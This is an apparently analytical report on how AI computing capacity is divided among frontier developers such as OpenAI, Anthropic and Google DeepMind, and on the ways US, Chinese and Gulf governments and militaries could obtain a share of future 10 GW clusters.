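Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) estimated how much computing power five frontier developers (companies and labs that train the most capable models) had at the end of 2025. The totals cover research, training and serving users.

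| Developer | H100-equivalents, central estimate | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own disclosure of power capacity |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chips and a rough guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A competitor's estimate of its power capacity |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chips and a rough guess at the lab's share |
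| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX's filings and data on its sites |

OpenAI disclosed that it had 1.9 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, up from 0.6 GW a year earlier. To convert this to H100-equivalents, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats it as IT power and assumes that each year's new capacity had the same mix of chips as Nvidia's sales. An H100 needs about 1.45 kilowatts of IT power, while a GB200 needs 2.09 kilowatts and has the computing power of 2.5 H100s. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gave 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the estimate based on power.

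The Anthropic estimate of 1.4 GW has a weaker source, a memo to investors from OpenAI, which had an interest in making its competitor look small. The estimate is about three-quarters of OpenAI's capacity, yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Capacity added late in the year and cheaper chips could explain the difference. Epoch AI's site data offer some support for the estimate, since Amazon's New Carlisle campus alone had about 470,000 H100-equivalents for Anthropic.

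For DeepMind, Epoch AI started from the 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned. It assumed that 69% were installed and that DeepMind used 46% of those:

5.0 million × 0.69 × 0.46 ≈ 1.6 million

The 46% could be anywhere from 32% to 67%. Google has disclosed that about half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business, but that half includes running DeepMind's models for companies. Meta's total depends on a similar guess about how much computing its recommendation systems use. OpenAI's narrow lead over DeepMind is therefore uncertain, but OpenAI almost certainly had more computing power than Anthropic.

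The five central estimates add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the total in service worldwide at about 16 million, assuming that chips take three months to install, which would give the five developers 38%. If installation takes six months, the world total falls to 12 million and the five have about half, or slightly less if the same delay applies to Google's and Meta's chips. Most AI computing therefore probably went elsewhere, for example to recommendation systems, smaller language-model developers, image generation and biology.

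### Suppliers that are also investors

Both OpenAI and Anthropic get much of their computing from companies that own part of them. These suppliers can profit from both the developers' cloud bills and a rise in the value of their stakes. According to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, Amazon reported a $12.3 billion gain in one quarter, mainly from its Anthropic shares.

Anthropic has committed to pay three cloud companies a minimum of about $276 billion, whether or not it uses the capacity, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). Google is due $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes the money only as the companies deliver the capacity. Amazon's share covers up to 5 GW of its Trainium chips. Under a separate agreement, Broadcom will supply Anthropic with about 3.5 GW of Google's TPUs from 2027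 through 2031, according to InterCapital's *Meet the Father of Claude*.

These suppliers have little formal control over Anthropic. The company disclosed in its November share prospectus, *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), that its "strategic business partners" mainly hold non-voting shares. Their leverage comes from supplying Anthropic's computing power. Anthropic warned investors that Amazon, Google and Microsoft could put their own needs first and could learn about its plans from its orders, Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*.

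OpenAI has a similar relationship with Microsoft. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue (the direct cost of providing its products) went to Microsoft. Microsoft owns the Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which it shares or will share with OpenAI. Oracle owns the Abilene campus, where Epoch AI lists OpenAI as the only user. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company, runs several smaller sites for OpenAI. Having more than one supplier gives OpenAI some protection if Microsoft needs its chips back.

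### Renting from a competitor

Anthropic also rents computing from SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. In May, Anthropic took over all of Colossus 1, with over 220,000 Nvidia GPUs, and part of Colossus 2. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, though either company could cancel on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

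SpaceX had a practical reason to rent out Colossus 1. Constantin (2026) reports in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* that the company's engineers had trouble with mismatched chips and with delays in the links to its other data centers. Alderson (2026) explains in *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* that Anthropic was so short of computing power that it had begun counting use at busy times more heavily against its subscribers' limits.

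The arrangement's maximum value had reached $84.5 billion by late September, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026), and $120.5 billion after further deals through October, according to Forlini. In November SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said Anthropic wanted another 10 GW, according to Seyfferth's *Musk* (2026). This claim comes from the seller, and neither company has announced a contract for the extra capacity.

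Companies could quickly lose some of the computing power counted in these totals. Musk described SpaceX's original agreement with Anthropic as a 180-day lease that either side could then end on 90 days' notice. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term because "I thought we might need the compute back at some point," according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*. If he described it correctly, the 180 days ended around early November. SpaceX could give notice in early December and have the chips back by March 2027, far sooner than Anthropic could build a replacement.

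Short leases are also expensive. Google has agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for 110,000 GPUs starting in October 2026, or about $11.50 per GPU-hour. Epoch AI's documentation cites a 2025 survey price of $3.30 for a GB200 on a long contract. Google's price is about three and a half times as high, if its GPUs are of that generation. Epoch AI wrote in May that rental prices had risen by about 30% so far in 2026, which explains only a small part of the difference.

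Anthropic can afford such prices for a while, but they reduce its profits. It spent $5 billion, or 29% of its revenue, on short-term computing in the third quarter of 2026 and went from a $974 million operating profit to a $567 million operating loss, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026).

SpaceX seems to expect high prices to last. According to 凤凰网, the company forecasts $300–500 billion in revenue once 10 GW of computing is running. If that is a yearly figure, it equals $30–50 billion per gigawatt, compared with about $48 billion per gigawatt of IT power under Google's lease. A 10 GW cluster would then earn back its $400 billion cost in about a year. Such returns would attract many more builders, so prices could stay that high only if shortages of chips and power stopped them from building.

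### Going straight to the chip maker

Developers can also avoid the cloud companies. In its Anthropic Direct program, Anthropic gets chips through suppliers such as Broadcom, and other companies find the land, arrange the power and run the buildings. Forlini reports that the program's leases last five years and will cost $125.2 billion before interest.

Anthropic will have more control over these sites but will still own little. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

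Direct deals give chip makers more say in who gets computing. Nvidia used to sell mostly to cloud companies, which chose their own customers. It now has a strong interest in those customers, and it has told investors that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue through other companies' clouds. Epoch AI is nearly certain that this was OpenAI. Broadcom has gone further by promising to cover losses on loans for Anthropic's chips. A developer without such support from a chip maker has to find lenders who will accept the whole risk, or rent whatever computing the cloud companies have left.

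### Dividing three 10 GW clusters

Nobody has signed a contract for a 10 GW cluster, so any division of three of them has to extend today's deals. The example below makes these assumptions:

- Oracle, Amazon and Google each own one cluster, and all the contracts refer to facility power.
- OpenAI uses all of Oracle's cluster, as it does at Abilene.
- Anthropic takes the full 5 GW of its Amazon deal in Amazon's cluster and its full 3.5 GW of TPUs in Google's.
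- DeepMind uses 46% of Google's cluster, the same share as Epoch AI's central estimate for all of Google's computing.
- Each developer uses half of its capacity to serve users, a third for research and a sixth for the final training of its models.

The last assumption is based partly on OpenAI's computing use, which in 2025 was divided about equally between serving users and developing models. Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's development computing in 2024 went to research and experiments, not final training runs, but the two-to-one ratio used here is a guess.

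| | Power | Share of the three clusters | Final training | Research | Serving users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 10.0 GW | 33% | 1.7 GW | 3.3 GW | 5.0 GW |
| Anthropic | 8.5 GW | 28% | 1.4 GW | 2.8 GW | 4.3 GW |
| Google DeepMind | 4.6 GW | 15% | 0.8 GW | 1.5 GW | 2.3 GW |
| Other customers and uses | 6.9 GW | 23% | not estimated | not estimated | not estimated |

Three 10 GW clusters would therefore not lead to a single 10 GW training run. OpenAI's largest run would use at most 1.7 GW, less than the 2.7 GW that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin is due to draw. With the equal three-way split that Epoch AI suggested in August 2025, the run could use 3.3 GW. The division can also change from hour to hour, because a developer can give some of its chips to research when fewer people are using its products. Anthropic's limits at busy times show that this demand is uneven.

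Two other figures suggest that 8.5 GW is reasonable for Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that the company expects to incur $451.6 billion of its obligations, mostly for computing, by the end of 2030. That is about $106 billion a year from October 2026, enough for 9 to 11 GW at the $10–12 billion per gigawatt that SemiAnalysis gave for AI cloud revenue. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) finds that Anthropic could emit 32 million metric tons of carbon dioxide in 2028. If each megawatt-hour produced 0.4 tons, about the rate of an efficient gas plant, that would mean an average of 9 GW. But both figures cover everything Anthropic uses, so it would get 8.5 GW from these clusters only if they held most of its contracted capacity.

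The result depends most on who owns the clusters. If SpaceX built the third cluster instead of Amazon and leased all of it to Anthropic, as Musk says Anthropic wants, Anthropic would have 13.5 GW, or 45% of the total. If SpaceX later took its cluster back, Anthropic would keep 3.5 GW, or 12%. Meta's lab gets nothing in the table, but if Meta owned one of the clusters and gave the lab the same share of it as the lab now has of Meta's chips, the lab would have about 5 GW.

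Even these large shares would not give one company control of the world's computing. If chip output grows in line with TSMC's packaging plans, the world will have about 180 GW of AI capacity by the spring of 2029. Three 10 GW clusters would be a sixth of that, and OpenAI's 10 GW would be about 6%. OpenAI already had about 8% of world capacity at the end of 2025, counting its 1.9 GW of IT power plus cooling and other overhead. It would need much more than one 10 GW cluster to keep that share.

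### Will only a few developers remain?

Rising costs could leave only two or three companies able to build at the frontier. OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In a scenario Epoch AI described in May, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's computing power and keep growing a third faster than the world total. They would have 40% after two and a half years and over 80% after five.

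Epoch AI offered this as an illustration, and the last part is unlikely. As the two companies' share rises, they have to outbid more of the other users, many of whom have long contracts or profitable uses for their chips. Google, for example, is unlikely to stop using its chips for video recommendations to free up TPUs for Anthropic. But the first doubling looks plausible. Outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5–6 GW each by the end of 2026, and OpenAI expected to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

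The opposing view is that leasing lets more developers compete, because they don't need to build their own data centers. Anthropic is the best evidence. It reached the frontier while owning almost no data centers, and when it ran short of computing power it could rent more from a competitor, SpaceX. SpaceX has not had to give up its own AI work to provide it. Its two Colossus sites had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents in mid-2026. Subtracting Colossus 1 and the chips promised to Google leaves around 800,000, minus whatever part of Colossus 2 Anthropic uses. SpaceXAI had about 615,000 at the end of 2025.

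Smaller developers have gained much less computing from leasing. Reflection AI, a startup, pays SpaceX $150 million a month. At Google's price, that would rent about 18,000 GPUs, or less than 4% of the computing Anthropic had at the end of 2025. SpaceX receives $2.32 billion a month from Anthropic's original lease, Google's lease and Reflection's lease combined, and Anthropic and Google pay 94% of it. So far the leases have mostly moved computing from SpaceX, one of the five largest developers, to two others.

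A small group of owners therefore seems likely to supply perhaps five large developers, with OpenAI and Anthropic growing fastest. Google is the best protected of the five because it designs its own chips, owns its data centers and has other businesses to pay for them. Anthropic has more suppliers than most, but its suppliers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all compete with it, and SpaceX can cancel on 90 days' notice.

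A fall in demand could help smaller developers more than the present leases do. If a large tenant stopped growing, its landlords would have spare chips to rent, and Anthropic might try to sublet capacity it has to pay for anyway. Prices would then fall toward the cost of running the chips, and a startup could rent many times what Reflection gets now. The fall in demand would also make lenders less willing to finance new clusters, so fewer companies would build them.

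## How would governments and militaries get a share?

Companies have replaced governments as the main owners of AI computing. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that companies' share of the computing power in its dataset rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025, while the public sector's share fell below 20%. The dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's AI capacity, so the percentages are rough, but the direction is clear. If several 10 GW clusters open around 2030, governments will probably use a small part of them, mostly as paying customers. No armed force has announced a gigawatt-scale AI cluster of its own.

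### The gap between public and private machines

In 2019 the leading AI supercomputer was Summit, at the US government's Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. By March 2025 it was xAI's Colossus, with over 50 times Summit's performance. Performance had grown 2.7-fold a year for leading company machines and 1.9-fold for public ones, so the ratio between them had risen by about 40% a year.

The largest US government supercomputers draw 30 to 40 MW. El Capitan, which Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory uses for nuclear weapons research, draws about 30 MW, and Aurora, at Argonne National Laboratory, draws about 39 MW. A 1 GW commercial site draws about 26 times as much as Aurora. El Capitan cost around $600 million and has about 44,000 chips, each roughly as fast as an H100 at the arithmetic that AI uses. Epoch AI has estimated that Amazon's New Carlisle campus has the computing power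 of roughly 700,000 H100s and a cost of $35 billion.

The Pentagon is only beginning to build on a commercial scale. Army Secretary Dan Driscoll called a planned site at Fort Bliss, Texas, "the first hyper-scale data center that the Pentagon has ever done," according to Task & Purpose. The Army wants about 100 MW of computing there at first, according to the Texas Tribune (2026), and a private company will build and operate it. China's military also depends on companies. It buys commercial AI systems, including DeepSeek models for coordinating swarms of unmanned vehicles, according to Anthropic's *2028* (2026).

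A secret military cluster is possible, but a gigawatt site would be hard to hide. Satellites would show its cooling equipment and power supply.

### Machines that governments own

A government can buy its own cluster if the legislature provides the money. In the United States, Congress funds the supercomputers at the Energy Department's national laboratories. President Trump created the department's current AI program, the Genesis Mission, by executive order in November 2025. It is meant to combine the laboratories' computers and scientific data with AI models, including those of private companies.

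The largest machine the department has announced, Solstice at Argonne, would have 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips. At about 2.7 kilowatts of facility power per chip, it would draw about 270 MW. That is seven times as much as Aurora but less than 3% of 10 GW. Some of the new machines are only partly public. At Oak Ridge, the chipmaker AMD and its partners are supplying equipment and capital for two machines and will share the computing with the department.

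The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, ordered a plan, due within 90 days, to give military and intelligence agencies enough advanced computing. The plan should include new high-security AI facilities and a range for testing AI. The memorandum set no size or budget for the facilities, which depend on funding from Congress. It also directed the Energy Department to develop AI for national security through the Genesis Mission.

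Money is the main limit on this approach. A $400 billion cluster would cost about 40% of the annual US defense budget of roughly $1 trillion, and its chips would last only about five years. The government would also have to get chips and memory from suppliers that have promised most of their output to other customers.

### Leasing federal land

A federal law, 10 U.S.C. 2667, lets military departments lease out land that they are not using but do not want to sell. The tenant must pay at least the lease's market value, in cash or in kind. A July 2025 executive order required the military to find suitable sites for data centers. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) explains that the government may keep ownership of the land and the right to inspect the site. Neither entitles the government to use the data center's chips.

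What the government receives differs from one lease to another:

| Site or offer | Latest known status | What the government would get |
|---|---|---|
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Lease negotiations since July 2026 | Payment for the land and more power for the grid |
| Fort Bliss, Texas | Press reports of a signed lease in December 2026 | Payment and reportedly part of the computing |
| Dugway Proving Ground, Utah | Exclusive negotiations since March 2026 | Payment and reportedly part of the computing |
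| Nine Army bases | Proposals due January 18, 2027 | Backup power for the bases |
| Five Air Force bases | No bids for one of them, Arnold | Payment and first call on some power in a blackout |
| Three Air Force and Space Force bases in Alaska | Proposals were due in May 2026 | Payment for the land |

The Army initially sought to make money by leasing land for commercial data centers. Its January 2026 solicitation, reproduced in SAM Daily's *Enhanced use lease for commercial data centers* (2026), offered 50-year leases at four bases and stated its objective as "to maximize the financial return." Projects had to be viable without any commitment from the Army.

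In March the Army chose two companies for exclusive negotiations, according to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026). The investment firm Carlyle would build a data center on 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss, and the data center company CyrusOne would build one on 1,201 acres at Dugway. The Army expected the Fort Bliss site to start operating in fiscal year 2027 and the Dugway site in 2029. *Enlisting the Army in the AI Boom*, published by the magazine In These Times, cited a journalist at Military.com in reporting in December that Carlyle had leased the Fort Bliss land.

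These two projects are the best evidence that a lease can provide computing as well as rent. The Army said the projects would give soldiers more computing power, and CRE Daily's *Data Center Development Accelerates on Army Bases* reports that the Army will keep rights to part of each site's capacity. That share will matter more than the size of the site. Bisnow's *Army Taps KKR And Carlyle For $4B Of Data Centers* puts the cost at $2 billion each. At $40 billion per gigawatt, including chips, $2 billion would pay for only 50 MW, so the estimate probably leaves out much of the hardware.

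The Air Force would mainly lease out land for AI data centers. Edwards Air Force Base's *Have questions about the solicitation for AI data centers?* says that the sites will mostly serve commercial customers and that the Air Force does not promise to use them. A unit that wanted computing there would have to negotiate a separate contract. The rent could help pay for facilities such as gyms and chapels. If a developer builds a dedicated power source, the base gets the first chance to buy its power when the grid fails.

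In November the Army offered land at nine bases on different terms. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the leases would last 25 years and that the Army will reject any proposal for a data center without a power plant, though it will consider a power plant alone. Developers must be able to run the base for 14 days if the public grid fails, according to *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026). The Army is therefore asking for reliable electricity in return for its land, as *Army offers its land to private companies for power plants, data centers* (Federal News Network, 2026) also reports. Fort Hood and Fort Bragg were also in the January offer, which suggests that its terms did not produce a deal for all the land there.

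The Department of Energy's program has moved slowly. In 2025 the department chose four sites for private data centers: Savannah River, Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge and a former uranium plant at Paducah, Kentucky. By October it had invited proposals for every site except Paducah, according to Nuclear News' *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).

The largest known proposal is at Savannah River. In July 2026, the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a 1 GW data center. The proposal includes about 2 GW of on-site generation, first from gas and later from nuclear power (NNSA, 2026). The announcement reserves no computing for the government, and the agency still has to agree on a lease and complete safety and security reviews.

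### Which federal sites have enough power?

The government can own a site without having the electricity to run a data center there. RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (March 2026) compared 17 Energy Department sites with two private data centers and three retired power plants. It scored each on energy supply, the surrounding energy system, other infrastructure, the environment, and government and community conditions.

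Most sites showed moderate potential. The highest-ranked were the private Stargate site and the Pantex nuclear weapons plant, both in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri, which makes non-nuclear parts for weapons. Neither Pantex nor Kansas City is among the department's four choices. The department may have had good reasons, since it is awkward to bring thousands of construction workers into a working weapons plant. RAND's ranking shows only relative potential by 2030, so a high rank does not mean that 10 GW is available.

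Miller's *Notification of AI Data Center No Proposal* reports that the companies interested in the Air Force's offer of land at Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee decided not to bid. In April the Air Force offered 12 more parcels, covering 4,700 acres in Alaska, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Invites AI Firms to Build up to 12 Data Centers*. Alaska's main grid has a peak demand of less than 1 GW, so a large cluster there would need its own power supply.

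### Buying cloud services

Renting from cloud companies is usually the fastest way for a government to get computing. It requires a budget but no special law beyond ordinary procurement rules. In December 2022 the Pentagon awarded Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle contracts worth up to $9 billion in total through 2028, covering work at every classification level from unclassified to top secret. Renting 1 GW of AI computing costs $10–12 billion a year, so the whole $9 billion would cover less than a year.

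Amazon has a much larger plan, announced in November 2025, to invest up to $50 billion in nearly 1.3 GW of AI and supercomputing capacity for US government customers, including for classified work. This is the closest thing to a gigawatt-scale government cluster, but Amazon will own it and spread it across several of its cloud regions. The government has not committed to renting all of it.

The known plans total just under 1.8 GW, which is less than a fifth of one 10 GW cluster even if the government used all of it. The three largest laboratory machines draw about 0.1 GW, Solstice would add 0.27 GW, and Amazon's plan and the first phase at Fort Bliss account for the rest.

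More computing would not necessarily give the military better AI. Approval for a model to do secret-level work can take over 12 months, Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, an essay for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis. Graylin cites reports that planners of the recent US operations in Iran used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. The June memorandum gave agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures so they can adopt the newest models from several vendors.

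Renting also makes a military dependent on its supplier. Under the memorandum, agencies must ensure, through contract terms or other means, that no company can switch off or degrade an AI system the military relies on, or change it without approval. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) notes that agencies must also help protect frontier models and data centers from foreign adversaries. That help can include vetting employees and improving physical security, so the government may gain influence over sites it neither owns nor rents.

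### Moving to the front of the line

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to fill orders for national defense before other orders. When an agency marks an order as having priority, the company must normally accept it and delay other customers if necessary. The company passes the same priority on to its suppliers. The government still pays for what it buys, and the act protects the company from lawsuits over the orders it delays.

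The Pentagon routinely uses such orders for weapons and parts. Epoch AI notes that the government invoked the act over 100 times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Using it for AI is more contentious. In February 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, threatened to use it against Anthropic in a dispute over limits on military use of the company's models. That dispute was about access to a model, but the same law could give a government cluster priority for equipment.

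If the Pentagon ordered 13 GW of gas turbines for a 10 GW cluster, the order would take up about eight months of GE Vernova's present output. If the company filled that order first, utilities and data center developers could get their turbines up to eight months later. The cluster would open sooner, but the country would have no more turbines overall.

The act is less useful for chips because the most important factories are abroad. Washington can give orders to Nvidia, to Micron and to TSMC's plants in Arizona, but not to TSMC in Taiwan or SK hynix in South Korea. Ordering computing time at American data centers would avoid that problem, but it is unclear whether courts would let the government claim most of a company's computing this way, especially outside a war. Most of the act's powers also expire unless Congress renews them.

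### A national project

The most far-reaching option is to merge private computing into one government-led project. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

Epoch AI estimated in July 2025 how large such a project could become by the end of 2027. It assumed that the government would combine most private AI computing, that political support would be ample, and that spending would reach the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon program did at its peak. The Manhattan Project peaked at 0.4% of GDP, equivalent to about $122 billion a year today, and Apollo at 0.8%, or $244 billion.

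Epoch AI calculated the amount of computing in two ways. Spending $244 billion a year for three years would buy enough for a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. Alternatively, if Nvidia's sales in the United States kept growing as they had, the country would have about 27 million H100-equivalents, which together could perform about 3 × 10²⁹ operations in 100 days. Epoch AI settled on 2 × 10²⁹, about 10,000 times the number used to train GPT-4.

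The chip estimate now looks realistic, since Nvidia alone was expected to produce almost that many chips in 2026. The four largest spenders also plan capital spending that year of about three times the annual cost of an Apollo-sized project. The government's main contribution would therefore be to bring the chips together in one project, which Epoch AI found would have four or five times as much computing as the largest private one.

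The power estimate is weaker. Epoch AI calculated that 27 million H100-equivalents would need only 7.4 GW, assuming a PUE of 1.1, a 40% yearly gain in energy efficiency and 40% utilization. The calculation gives 7.4 GW only if each chip draws 40% of its full power. But chips running at 40% of their maximum arithmetic speed in training still draw most of their full power, because they also use energy to move data.

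| Basis for the estimate | Power for 27 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI's assumptions | 7.4 GW |
| The same assumptions, with chips at full power | 18.5 GW |
| Colossus 2's computing per watt | About 28 GW |

Epoch AI suggested that 8.8 GW of new gas plants planned for 2027 could power the project at a single site, with the Defense Production Act used to give their equipment priority. If the higher estimates of demand are right, those plants would supply less than half of the power needed. Spreading the project over existing data centers would avoid most of the shortfall, because the chips there already have power.

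Epoch AI did not predict that a national project would happen, and it identified two other obstacles. A war over Taiwan might create the political will for a project while cutting off its supply of chips. Developers also need time for smaller test runs before they attempt a training run a thousand times larger than those for earlier models.

The law is another obstacle. Epoch AI assumed that the government could requisition power plants under the Defense Production Act, but the act's requisition powers lapsed in 1953. In 1952, the Supreme Court ruled in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* that President Truman could not seize steel mills without authority from Congress. The government would almost certainly need a new law to merge data centers against their owners' will, and the Constitution would require it to compensate them. Companies could join voluntarily, but they use about half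 of their computing to serve customers and would lose revenue for every chip they gave up.

*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that governments don't need to go this far. Modern armies depend on electricity, steel and computers, but private companies make most of these and the government is just one customer. The comparison works well for running finished models, which many companies can do at once. It works less well for training, because two governments can buy steel from the same mill, but only one at a time can use a whole cluster for a 100-day run.

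### State direction in China and state funds in the Gulf

China's government has more power over its companies than the U.S. government has over American ones, but it has not merged their computing. Graylin describes Chinese AI developers as fierce competitors with different businesses. For example, ByteDance competes for consumers in China, while MiniMax earns about 70% of its revenue abroad. Neither government knew much about DeepSeek's advances before January 2025, which suggests that Beijing was not directing them.

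The Chinese government steers these companies through rules and approvals. It has pressed leading developers to adapt their models to Chinese chips, and it requires them to get permission to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. A 2010 law on defense mobilization also lets it requisition civilian property in an emergency. It could therefore claim a share of a private cluster faster than the US government could, although the shortage of chips would limit how much computing it got.

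Gulf governments invest from the start, through companies such as G42 and Humain. But much of the computing is for American customers, and the US government controls the supply of chips. Gulf governments therefore own more of the buildings than the US government does, but have less control over which chips go into them. In return for their investment, they get rent, influence and some computing for their own use.

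### Will rivalry concentrate computing?

Competition between countries could lead each government to merge its country's computing into one cluster, or it could lead many companies to build their own. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, expects a mixture. Its *Why America Wins* estimates that China has about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips and the United States 75%. In its scenario, China puts two-thirds of its share into a single national effort, which then has 10% of the world's computing. American computing stays divided, but the leading company still has 15–20%, so China remains three to six months behind through 2028.

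The logic is sound, since a country with fewer chips gains more by pooling them, but the scenario's numbers have been less accurate. Chinese companies' known chips made up only about 5% of world computing at the end of 2025, or a quarter of what a 10 GW cluster of Huawei chips would hold. Even pooling all of them would have given China much less than the scenario assumes. American computing was also more scattered than the forecast for 2026–27, with OpenAI using less than a tenth of the world's total.

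Growth since then has been closer to the group's expectations. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected that the leading company would use about 10 GW by December 2027, and OpenAI's figure for that year is similar. Both figures are company totals across many sites, so several rivals could reach a similar size without any of them having a single 10 GW cluster.

Anthropic's *2028* argues for widening the American lead. It estimates that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese companies from *distilling* American models (training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers). It cites a study finding that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much computing as China's AI sector. It also expects that a close race would push companies on both sides to release models with less safety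 testing.

This is a case for keeping chips from China, which the United States could do without merging its own clusters. Anthropic would benefit from the policy because Chinese developers sell competing models at low prices. A larger lead over China also might not slow anyone down, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete hardest with one another, and that competition would continue even if China were weaker.

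Graylin argues that AI has no finish line at which one country gains a permanent advantage, and points out that the American monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted four years. He says the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while Washington was tightening its controls, and he credits Chinese innovation. Anthropic puts the gap at several months or more and blames its narrowing on distillation and loopholes in the controls.

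Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but either can catch a hare alone. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. He thinks the United States is chasing superintelligence by itself while China collects the smaller gains from using ordinary AI throughout its economy. If he is right, countries should prefer many data centers that serve factories, hospitals and offices over one enormous training cluster.

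His argument is strongest for commercial uses, where a model a few months behind is often good enough. It is weaker where AI speeds up AI research, because a small lead could grow. He accepts that national security is closer to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each side is tempted to exploit the other's restraint. He also accepts that chip controls could buy time in a war.

### Would rivals sabotage a dominant project?

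Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that no country could safely seek dominance on its own. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

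"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that if one country seemed close to building superintelligence, its rivals would fear that it would either dominate them or lose control of the system. They would have reason to stop it, first by spying and cyberattacks on the training run and then, if necessary, by attacking power plants or the data center itself. Expecting this response should deter every country from racing ahead alone. The paper recommends that governments make the threat clear, agree on how to limit escalation and keep large data centers away from cities.

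A single 10 GW site fits this theory well. Rivals would see it years before it opened, and an attacker could disable it by cutting the few transmission corridors that supply it, without reaching the chips. The Iran war has shown that states will attack data centers, but those attacks came after the fighting had begun, so they are little evidence of whether China or the United States would strike the other's territory in peacetime and risk a nuclear war.

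The theory also requires rivals to know when an attack is necessary. Satellites can show a cluster's size but not how close its owner is to superintelligence, and rivals might not detect an advance in algorithms. If they waited for proof, they could attack too late, but attacking on suspicion could start a war over an ordinary training run.

Spreading computing across many sites makes sabotage even harder. In Epoch AI's 23-site design, destroying one data center would leave 22 others. An attacker might do more damage through the software that links them, but attacking enough commercial sites to stop the project could also disrupt banks and hospitals that use the same clouds. A government that fears sabotage therefore has a reason to spread out its computing and leave much of it with several companies.

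That suggests the United States will have many clusters, and the government will rent from several owners. China has a stronger reason to pool its chips, but its companies still compete for them. A sudden loss of chip supplies from Taiwan could change this in both countries, because existing data centers would be almost impossible to replace and each government would have to decide which companies could keep using their data centers.
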